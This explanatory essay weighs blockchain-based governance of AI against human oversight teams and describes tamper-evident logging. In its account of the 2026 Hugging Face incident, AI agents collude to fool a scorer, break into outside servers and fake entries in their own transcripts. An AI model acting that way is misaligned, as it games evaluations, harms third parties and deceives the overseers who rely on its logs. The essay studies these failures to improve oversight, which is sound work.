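# Governing AI by decentralised economic mechanisms or by trusted human oversight teams: the trade-offs

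## The dispute and the terms it uses

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what an AI system and its developer have done, deciding whether that was acceptable, and acting on that decision. In 2026 people still do most of this work. An oversight team is any group of developer staff, government testers or outside assessors that reads records, runs tests and writes reports. Outside assessors include embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with some of an employee's access.

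Critics of this arrangement would hand much of the work to cryptoeconomic mechanisms, which are sets of rules that combine cryptography with financial rewards and penalties so that self-interested parties behave as the designers intend. Many computers would keep a record, misbehaving parties would lose deposits, and software would carry out votes, replacing an inspector whom everyone has to believe. The critics expect this to be harder to corrupt than a committee. Various people have made parts of this argument since 2014, and they disagree about what the mechanism should control and who should have a say in it.

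In an imaginary case, a laboratory runs 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands and using software tools, over a weekend in a test network with no permitted route to the internet. On Monday a technician checks the record of the gateway between the network and the outside world and finds one connection to a server that the laboratory does not own. The time fits the activity of one agent, but that agent's own log has no entries for that minute.

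Several explanations fit these facts. The agent may have found a gap and used it. An engineer may have left a software updater running, in which case the agent was not involved. Or the agent may have got out and somebody deleted the line. Someone must establish what happened, judge whether it was a breach or a configuration error, decide what follows (a fine, a halt to the tests, a warning to the server's owner), and enforce that decision even if the laboratory would rather carry on. A mechanism may well do one of these jobs better than a team and another much worse.

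### The vocabulary

A log is the stored record of what an AI system received, produced and did. Whoever administers the machine that stores the log can usually edit it.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If a laboratory publishes the hash of every agent's log each midnight, anyone who later obtains a log can recompute its hash and compare the two. This makes the log tamper-evident, which means that readers can detect a later change but nothing prevents one. A match proves only that the file is the one that existed at midnight, so it would not reveal that somebody had deleted a line before then.

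A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, using a fixed procedure to agree on its contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between the two technologies, compares it to a public bulletin board on which people can only add messages. The survey also explains that every validating computer repeats every computation, which is expensive, so blockchains charge fees and designers keep heavy work outside the blockchain, or "off-chain". The 1,000 agents, their full logs, the gateway and the laboratory's power supply are all off-chain, and a realistic design would put little more than hashes on the chain.

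A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when its conditions are met. People usually compare it to a vending machine, which releases a can when someone inserts the right coins, without a shopkeeper's approval.

Smart contracts can hold money, which makes penalties possible. A stake is a deposit that guarantees a party's good conduct, and slashing is the confiscation of that deposit once someone has established misconduct. Some blockchains already penalise their validating computers this way. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025), a design in which AI agents vet assets before investors can buy digital shares in them, extends the practice to the agents. Its contract would slash a stake by calling a function with three inputs: the agent, the amount and the reason. A computer can easily handle the first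 two, but the design also needs a source for the reason.

An oracle is a service or procedure that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract. In a common design, several servers fetch the same data independently and a program combines their answers, which works as long as the dishonest servers stay below some fraction, for instance a third. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. In the laboratory's case, an oracle could reliably report that the gateway's record contains a connection, but not whether the agent made it.

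### Automated, decentralised, trustless

People tend to use these three words for the same thing, and a good deal of the dispute is confusion between them.

A process is automated when a rule takes effect without a person approving the step. Kolber (2018), in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, argued that the fear of intelligent machines is really a fear of giving machines control over important matters, and that control is separate from intelligence. A contract that confiscates a deposit, for example, exercises control without being intelligent. A single party can also automate a process. The laboratory could write a ten-line script that shuts down all 1,000 agents at the first outbound connection, and as its sole owner could delete it whenever it chose.

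Allen and colleagues informally define a decentralised system as one over which no single entity, or small cluster of entities, can exert meaningful control. People voting with paper ballots can meet this definition without any automation. For example, a panel of seven inspectors from seven countries is decentralised if five of them must agree before anything happens. Many cryptocurrency projects, by contrast, are "decentralized in name only", a phrase the survey repeats.

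"Trustless", the strongest of these terms, means that users need not rely on any particular party's honesty. Comparing hashes comes close, since anyone with the file can compute its hash. Most other systems called trustless shift the reliance to the majority of validators, the programmers who wrote the contract, or the company whose server the oracle reads. The property also doesn't depend on decentralisation. Allen and colleagues point out that cryptographic proofs of correct computation work the same way whether one company or thousands of strangers run the system.

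An argument for one of these properties therefore doesn't support the others. If the problem with the Monday investigation is that reviewers take three weeks, automation helps, while adding more parties who must agree will probably make it slower. Spreading the decision among independent parties helps if the problem is that the laboratory chose the reviewers, and this can be done without writing any code.

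### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro (2014) suggested early on, in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, that smart contracts might serve as infrastructure for making AI systems follow legal and safety rules. The better-known text is a July 2016 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. "X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The essay also appears in *Proof of Stake*, a collection of Buterin's writing.

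Buterin claimed that AI safety and cryptoeconomics share the problem of regulating a complex, clever system with a simple, dumb one that is inflexible once it exists. He wrote that AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while cryptoeconomics is about agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. In cryptoeconomics, the dumb agent is the protocol and the clever agents are its users, who look for ways to profit from the letter of the rules. His example was The DAO, a fund built on smart contracts, whose code had just produced a result that its developers never intended.

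Buterin went on to list remedies that blockchain developers were trying. They gave curators enough power to rescue a fund but too little to loot it. They imposed delays, so that a programmer could prove, for example, that a certain action can never happen in under seven days. They had separate teams build the same component, in the hope that the others would catch one team's mistake. He thought a general proof of "honesty" was impossible. Buterin was comparing two research fields and proposing that they share ideas, not that blockchains govern AI laboratories, and the curators in his example are people. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, quotes him describing existing blockchains as "in many ways a joke".

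In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson (2019) took published lists of the ways advanced AI could become dangerous, asked what would block each one, and arrived at eleven "axioms". These include licences for access to AI technology, an identity code for every critical component, ethical rules stored on a blockchain where nobody can alter them, an audit trail, and petitions that automatically cut an errant AI off from resources. The scheme relies on smart contracts, under which each generation of AI would have to license key components from the generation before, and a component would not activate if any party to the contract detected a violation.

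Carlson wants this machinery because a self-improving AI might turn malevolent "within a fraction of a second", before any human monitor could notice. That argument supports only automation, and it counts against large public blockchains, which take seconds or minutes to settle an entry. Carlson argues for decentralisation separately, on the ground that dispersed private authority is less likely than a central one to become corrupt throughout, or to fall to hackers and spies. The paper calls a blockchain audit trail "hack-free" but tests none of these claims. Carlson concedes that the axioms by themselves fail against a single AI that has already become dominant. The suggested answer is to require many AIs, perhaps 500 in a generation, to reach consensus before the next generation can start, which would make AIs the overseers instead of humans.

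Later versions differ sharply over who holds power. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel describes the network that he and his colleagues at SingularityNET are building. He would split its most dangerous reasoning ability into encrypted pieces on many machines, so that a thief finds no complete file to copy and only a coalition of machines can use it. He is more concerned with theft than with review. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), people pay into one market to authorise a deployed AI agent and into another to halt it, and the agent itself has no money and no say. *The Agent Economy* (2026), by contrast, proposes organisations whose voting members may be AI agents, with rewards for agents that report fraud. In the laboratory case, the design in *Resourced Authority* would let affected people pay to stop the suspect agent, and the one in *The Agent Economy* could let its fellow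 agents vote on whether to stop it.

### Four premises

None of these writers makes the whole case for preferring such a mechanism to an oversight team. The strongest version of that case needs four premises.

1. A human team's verdict depends on the integrity of both the logs and the reviewers, and an interested party can compromise either.
2. A mechanism that many parties run is harder to compromise.
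3. The questions that AI oversight must settle can take a form that such a mechanism can check and enforce.
4. Those who write, own or supply the mechanism do not bring back the trust that it exists to remove.

The premise about human weakness is hard to deny. The laboratory's missing log line shows one weakness, and AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers create another, a conflict of interest, when they pick their own safety auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments. This applies the cryptoeconomic idea of making the checker pay for mistakes, but without a blockchain. A reader can therefore accept that human teams are fragile and still want a better-designed human institution.

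Requiring several parties to approve an action can make a system harder to corrupt. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any given record-keeper. Under threshold approval, an action needs the consent of at least *k* out of *n* separate parties. If three of five keepers must consent, the attacker's chance of success drops below 1%, provided the five chances are independent. If all five keepers run the same faulty software, or answer to the same owner, the figure climbs back towards 10%. In the optimistic version of the argument, made for the asset-vetting design, an attacker would have to compromise several agents and put up collateral, which would be lost on detection. Goertzel, who favours decentralisation, warns that "a quorum is no protection if you can manufacture the quorum". *Resourced Authority* assumes that every participant is a distinct human and leaves the checking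 to some other system.

The case for decentralised mechanisms depends mostly on the claim that oversight questions can be put in a checkable form. Given a sound gateway record, a program can probably determine whether data left the test network, but it may not be able to determine whether the agent was trying to escape or had misread an instruction to "fetch the latest version". A research summary from the Social Science Research Council argues more generally that cryptographic methods for verifying developers' claims rest on shared but unexamined assumptions, which researchers need in order to turn a governance problem into a computation. Even enthusiasts include a fallback for questions that automated systems can't settle. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) describes committees of AI models serving as oracles, with disagreements referred to human arbiters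 or to a vote of a DAO (a group that manages its rules and funds through smart contracts and member votes).

There is also a practical obstacle. Allen and colleagues judge that AI governance enforced by blockchain is a coherent long-run vision but "remains technically premature", because current blockchains cannot handle the storage and computation that AI development demands. Most of them belong to an academic cryptocurrency initiative with industry funding, so they are not hostile to the technology. Better engineering might remove that obstacle, but it would not reveal what the agent was trying to do.

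A decentralised mechanism still depends on people to write the contract, sell the hardware and decide who may vote. Carlson would let a smart contract govern access to critical AI algorithms, subject to the consent of two-thirds, or all, of the authenticated signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles, a statement that 1,273 AI workers had signed at the time. The signatories would in effect be a very large committee, and someone would have to keep the list of members. Goertzel accepts that the main creators of his network "will have a privileged position for a while" and will be able to profit from it, but he thinks central control would be much worse. Garfinkel, in *Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, includes among the sceptical views of blockchains the possibility that existing institutions are "good enough". The word "decentralised" leaves out details that matter for the laboratory,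 such as whether the company that wrote the contract and pays for the oracle's servers also owns the gateway whose record those servers read.

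## How human teams inspect AI logs, and how they can fail or be misused

An outside team needs an AI company's permission to read its logs. In each case below, the developer gave access voluntarily, so it could negotiate who got access, what they saw and what they published.

The best-documented inspection followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into practice software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate, OpenAI let in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation.

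### The Hugging Face investigation, step by step

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had permission to investigate within a fixed scope. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later.

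The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good, whether its planned fixes would work, or whether this was one incident among many. METR's outline of a full investigation is much wider. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it includes tracing misbehaviour back to particular training runs and could take weeks or months. The question about other incidents looks more important now that California has sued OpenAI. The state filed the suit in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its attorney general as counting 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but a team confined to one week in July could neither support nor refute it.

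The team was due to spend two days on the premises. OpenAI invited it back twice, for two days each time, partly because the team's draft reports had pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI's staff extracted the records. The team could ask for more but could not search the company's systems itself, and it could not run the model behind most of the activity, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Most of the evidence was in transcripts, each the log of a single agent's run, including its "chain of thought", the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit it searched instead for any agent that had accessed the agents' message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also received a copy of the board, whose 1.2 million entries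 made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

To estimate how much was missing, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. The result suggested that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the team estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. This check is better than taking the company's word, since removing transcripts would leave messages without a sender. But it is weaker than it looks because both sets of records came from OpenAI.

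AI agents did most of the reading. The team asked to speak to the researchers handling the incident, and talked to nine of them in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together.

The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw agent reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. In return, the team could state at the top of the report whether the redactions mattered. It wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes as a result.

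The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own post-mortem. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 91 and 37 pages. OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis, and that it had separately engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the post-mortem before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims.

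When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post METR published. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI for a separate pilot review of the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the fixes OpenAI told them it had made.

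### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The trouble started when agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The test, ExploitGym, was flawed because agents cannot break into an estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs by the route they have to use.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but the agents spent days on large joint projects to fool it, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments to others. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues concluded that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, rather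 than to steal answers. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% managed it in places. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the faked entries the team found were small, obvious tests like this. The team searched for subtler ones and found none, but said it couldn't rule them out.

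### The embedded assessments of late 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that day that his company would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The main terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and by ITPro.

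| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
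| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its researchers can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI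 safety*. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest. OpenAI has also promised not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which evaluators in the summer pilot had no right to do.

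The assessors still have less access than an employee. An ordinary OpenAI researcher can walk over to a colleague's desk and isn't limited to one training run or a list of agreed questions. Thezvi notes that the assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. METR had said in October that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than METR's proposal. Apollo called its pilot a first step, and TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers access equal to an employee's necessary for a truly independent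 assessment.

OpenAI describes the agreements as the first phase of a longer programme and says it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments, but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, which its article discloses, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the published terms are enough to show that the pledge remains unmet.

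Anthropic has promised more than OpenAI but given fewer details. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Evaluators are to have access "comparable to an employee's", speak directly to staff, follow decisions about training and release, and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Only that last task is missing from OpenAI's agreements. Yet Anthropic also wrote that many details were still open, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Any comparison is therefore between Anthropic's stated intentions and OpenAI's actual contract terms, and commitments tend to narrow when lawyers put them into contracts.

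Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded safety evaluation over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They asked that no AI developer own or govern the evaluators, that the evaluators have no other significant business with developers, and that no payment depend on the findings. Accenture makes its living by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which raises the question of whether it meets the condition about other business. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would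 use its own funds.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A team inside a company relies on employees to answer its questions candidly. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company had parted with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

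Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October he wrote that the company had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access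 to it for her work and the IT department had failed to remove that access.

OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October statement from the company's research leaders. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They also said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. KJZZ carried an NPR report in which OpenAI said each of the three had broken its policies more than once. METR declined to comment.

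Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision. Either way, an employee OpenAI selects to speak to Apollo now knows that a colleague lost his job after months of talking to METR, and that he says nobody told him which conversation was the problem.

### Four ways a review can go wrong

A review can produce a bad verdict because honest reviewers have too much to read, insiders tamper with or withhold records, the company influences the reviewers, or the overseers abuse their position. Critics of human oversight often call it "fragile" or "corruptible" without distinguishing these causes. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

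Overload is the best-documented failure, since the reviewers reported it themselves. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even if each had held only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and about 65,000 hours for all 1,300. That is more than ten years of full-time work for a team of three. Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they had evaluated in June, do the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

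The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the team did not notice for some time, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Greenblatt, quoted in Mother Jones, described the analysis as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The choice of model was also awkward, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The team caught no lies in the model's analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed any. It thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

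The risk that human insiders will tamper with logs is mostly inferred. The public record of the Hugging Face case contains faked log entries, but AI agents made them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign to the contrary, though a careful deletion might not leave one. There is still good reason to think human insiders could tamper with logs. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over machines that ran the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The team judged it unlikely that the agents had altered the copy but could not rule it out. An employee with the same rights could have done the same things with less effort. The next section covers logs designed to expose such changes.

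OpenAI's contracts, on the other hand, do let it withhold information. It chose the dates for METR and the first batch of transcripts, it approves the employees who speak to Apollo, and "intellectual property" covers much of what an AI company knows. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used these rights to hide a finding. The first batch was too narrow, and OpenAI widened it when the team objected. Still, a company could mislead its assessors without altering any logs. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, gives an example in TecnoAndroid's article. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown because its developer trained it to pass that test, and only someone with access to the training data could find out.

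There is fairly strong evidence that AI companies influence their reviewers, but it doesn't show that this influence has changed a review's main conclusions. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting reviewers again, and they admitted that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors in any field disclose this much, and less candid ones probably feel similar pressure.

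Companies can also influence reviewers through money. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but Accenture does. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Influence can also come from a competitor. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. None of these sources shows a reviewer dropping a finding to please a company. Later sections discuss ways of paying reviewers that might reduce the pressure.

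Abuse by the overseers is the risk with the least evidence. AI companies told Reuters that they fear embedded evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and the summer pilot's use of escorts and company-issued devices is consistent with that fear. These accounts include no actual theft by an evaluator. An assessor could also exaggerate a danger to hurt a competitor, or a small group of approved evaluators could become able to delay any company's product. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had something like the second possibility in mind when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

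The dismissals are the closest to a real case of abuse, but the two sides disagree about who was responsible. If OpenAI is right, insiders involved in safety work mishandled confidential material, but if the three researchers are right, the company used its power to police information against people who had helped outsiders inspect it.

### What people can do that a fixed procedure cannot

The investigation also shows why one might still want people to do this work. Wijk and colleagues changed their questions as they learned more. They asked how OpenAI had selected its first 285 transcripts, saw that the selection was too narrow, and obtained four times as many. They misread "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages as the name of a project stage until their third visit, when they realised it was the name of an agent. A procedure written in July to check the transcripts supplied would have stopped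 after the first 285, and its writer would have had to foresee that agents might set up a message board.

People can also read an act in its context. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader that summarised the episode failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, reviewing the same episode, suggested that the first might have been too severe, because the other agents had approved of the submission. The human investigators saw a break-in disguised by a false description. Their interviews also gave them context that appears in no log of the attack. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board.

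Human investigators also make confidential material easier to handle. The three investigators read raw reasoning that OpenAI would not release, quoted it freely to the company and sparingly to the public, and told readers where they had paraphrased. If the only way to check their work had been to publish all the transcripts, OpenAI would almost certainly have refused, and a full release would have given readers working methods for attacking other people's servers. The drawback is that the public has to trust three people about what the unpublished transcripts contain.

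Finally, a team can give reasons for its verdict and say how confident it is in each part. Wijk and colleagues were sure that hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, fairly sure about the motive, and unable to rule out hidden tampering, and they explained why in each case. OpenAI can dispute their account of the motive, and another team with the same transcripts could test it. If they had reported only a "violation", there would be no reasoning to dispute or test, and OpenAI wouldn't learn from the report that many of its agents had been working on impossible tasks.

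## Keeping records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the records OpenAI gave them were unaltered. Cryptographers have worked on detecting such changes since the early 1990s. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposed system for recording what AI agents do, traces its methods to the hash chains that Haber and Stornetta devised for dating documents. Record-keeping is probably the part of oversight where a mechanism can help most, as long as people rely on it only to keep records.

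### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an agent's log has 1,000 entries. The logging program writes entry 1, computes its hash and copies that hash into entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including the copied hash, puts the result into entry 3, and so on. If an engineer later deletes entry 700, entry 701 still contains the deleted entry's hash. To hide the deletion, the engineer has to rewrite entry 701, which changes its hash, so every later entry has to be rewritten too.

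A computer can do all that rewriting in well under a second, so the chain gives no protection against whoever runs the machine unless somebody else already holds the last hash. If the laboratory sends that hash to an outsider at midnight, the last hash of a rewritten chain won't match the outsider's copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for agent logs, acknowledges a limit already found in Schneier and Kelsey's work on secure logging. Their method exposes changes to entries that the machine wrote before an intruder took it over, but it can't guarantee that later entries are accurate.

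Chains are inefficient for checking a single entry. To show that an early entry belongs to a chain of about a million, the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry, totalling more than 30 megabytes. A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by combining hashes in pairs.

Take four entries, A, B, C and D. The program hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and C's and D's together. Finally it hashes those two results into a single hash, called the root:

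root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, combines that with D's hash, combines the new hash with the one for A and B, and checks that the result matches the published root. This proof takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

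*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, also defines a consistency proof. It shows that today's log begins with yesterday's, so the operator has added entries without changing or removing any. For the million-entry log, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. An outsider who keeps yesterday's root can therefore check the operator every day without storing the log.

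### Two versions of the same log

An operator could still keep two trees. The laboratory could maintain one that includes the unexplained connection and one that omits it, then show the first to a government inspector and the second to an outside assessor. Both would receive valid proofs and see a log that only grows. *CertLedger* (2018) describes how this attack would work against certificate logs. The log's operator uses a tree that only the victim sees to prove that a false certificate is in the log, while everyone who watches the ordinary tree finds nothing wrong.

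Readers can discover such a split view only by comparing the roots they have received, a practice that cryptographers call gossip and that has been slow to come into use. In *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article on the logs he helped to design, Laurie wrote that nobody needs to trust a log because anyone can check it. He suggested that browsers and websites could swap roots whenever they connect. But in the later specification, Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log can show different readers different versions, so readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party until someone solves the problem.

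*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes giving the job to witnesses, independent organisations that sign roots, which takes very little computing power or storage. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last one it signed. If readers accept a root only when five of seven witnesses have signed it, any two accepted roots have at least three signers in common. The laboratory would then need at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting versions accepted.

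A blockchain can serve the same purpose, because the computers that run it agree on one sequence of entries and every reader can look up the same root. The laboratory then doesn't have to recruit witnesses, and publishing one root a night costs little. Laurie rejected designs based on Bitcoin, arguing that they waste energy and that readers must also trust the people who establish the consensus. He worked for Google, which ran its own certificate logs, but his objection about trust holds for any blockchain whose validators are few or closely connected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes using a blockchain, accepts that other kinds of outside log could also work. It rules out relying on a log inside the operator's own organisation, because readers would still have to trust the operator.

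### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates provide the best test of these ideas. A certificate is a file signed by a company, called a certificate authority, to vouch that a website's encryption key belongs to the owner of its address. By 2014 browsers accepted certificates from several hundred authorities, and any of them could vouch for any address. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued at least 531 false certificates, and someone used one to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Laurie writes that DigiNotar had known of the break-in for more than a month and lacked a complete record of the certificates it had issued. The company was bankrupt by late September.

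Google's response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public Merkle-tree logs run by various organisations. An authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to include it. Browsers refuse certificates that lack these timestamps. Chrome began enforcing this for all new certificates in 2018, and Apple followed that October. The people who check the logs mostly have something to lose or a professional interest. They include website owners looking for certificates they never requested, other authorities and researchers.

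Within a year of Chrome's first, partial logging requirement, Google found in the logs an unauthorised pre-certificate for google.com, which a Symantec-owned authority had issued on 14 September (Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec admitted to issuing 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec then audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

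A further inquiry in 2017 started with 127 certificates and grew to at least 30,000 by Google's count, according to eWeek's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL TLS Certificates*. Silicon UK's *Google And Symantec Clash Over Certificate ‘Failures’* reports that Symantec called that figure "exaggerated and misleading". All the major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* also credits the logs with exposing WoSign, a Chinese authority that had backdated certificates.

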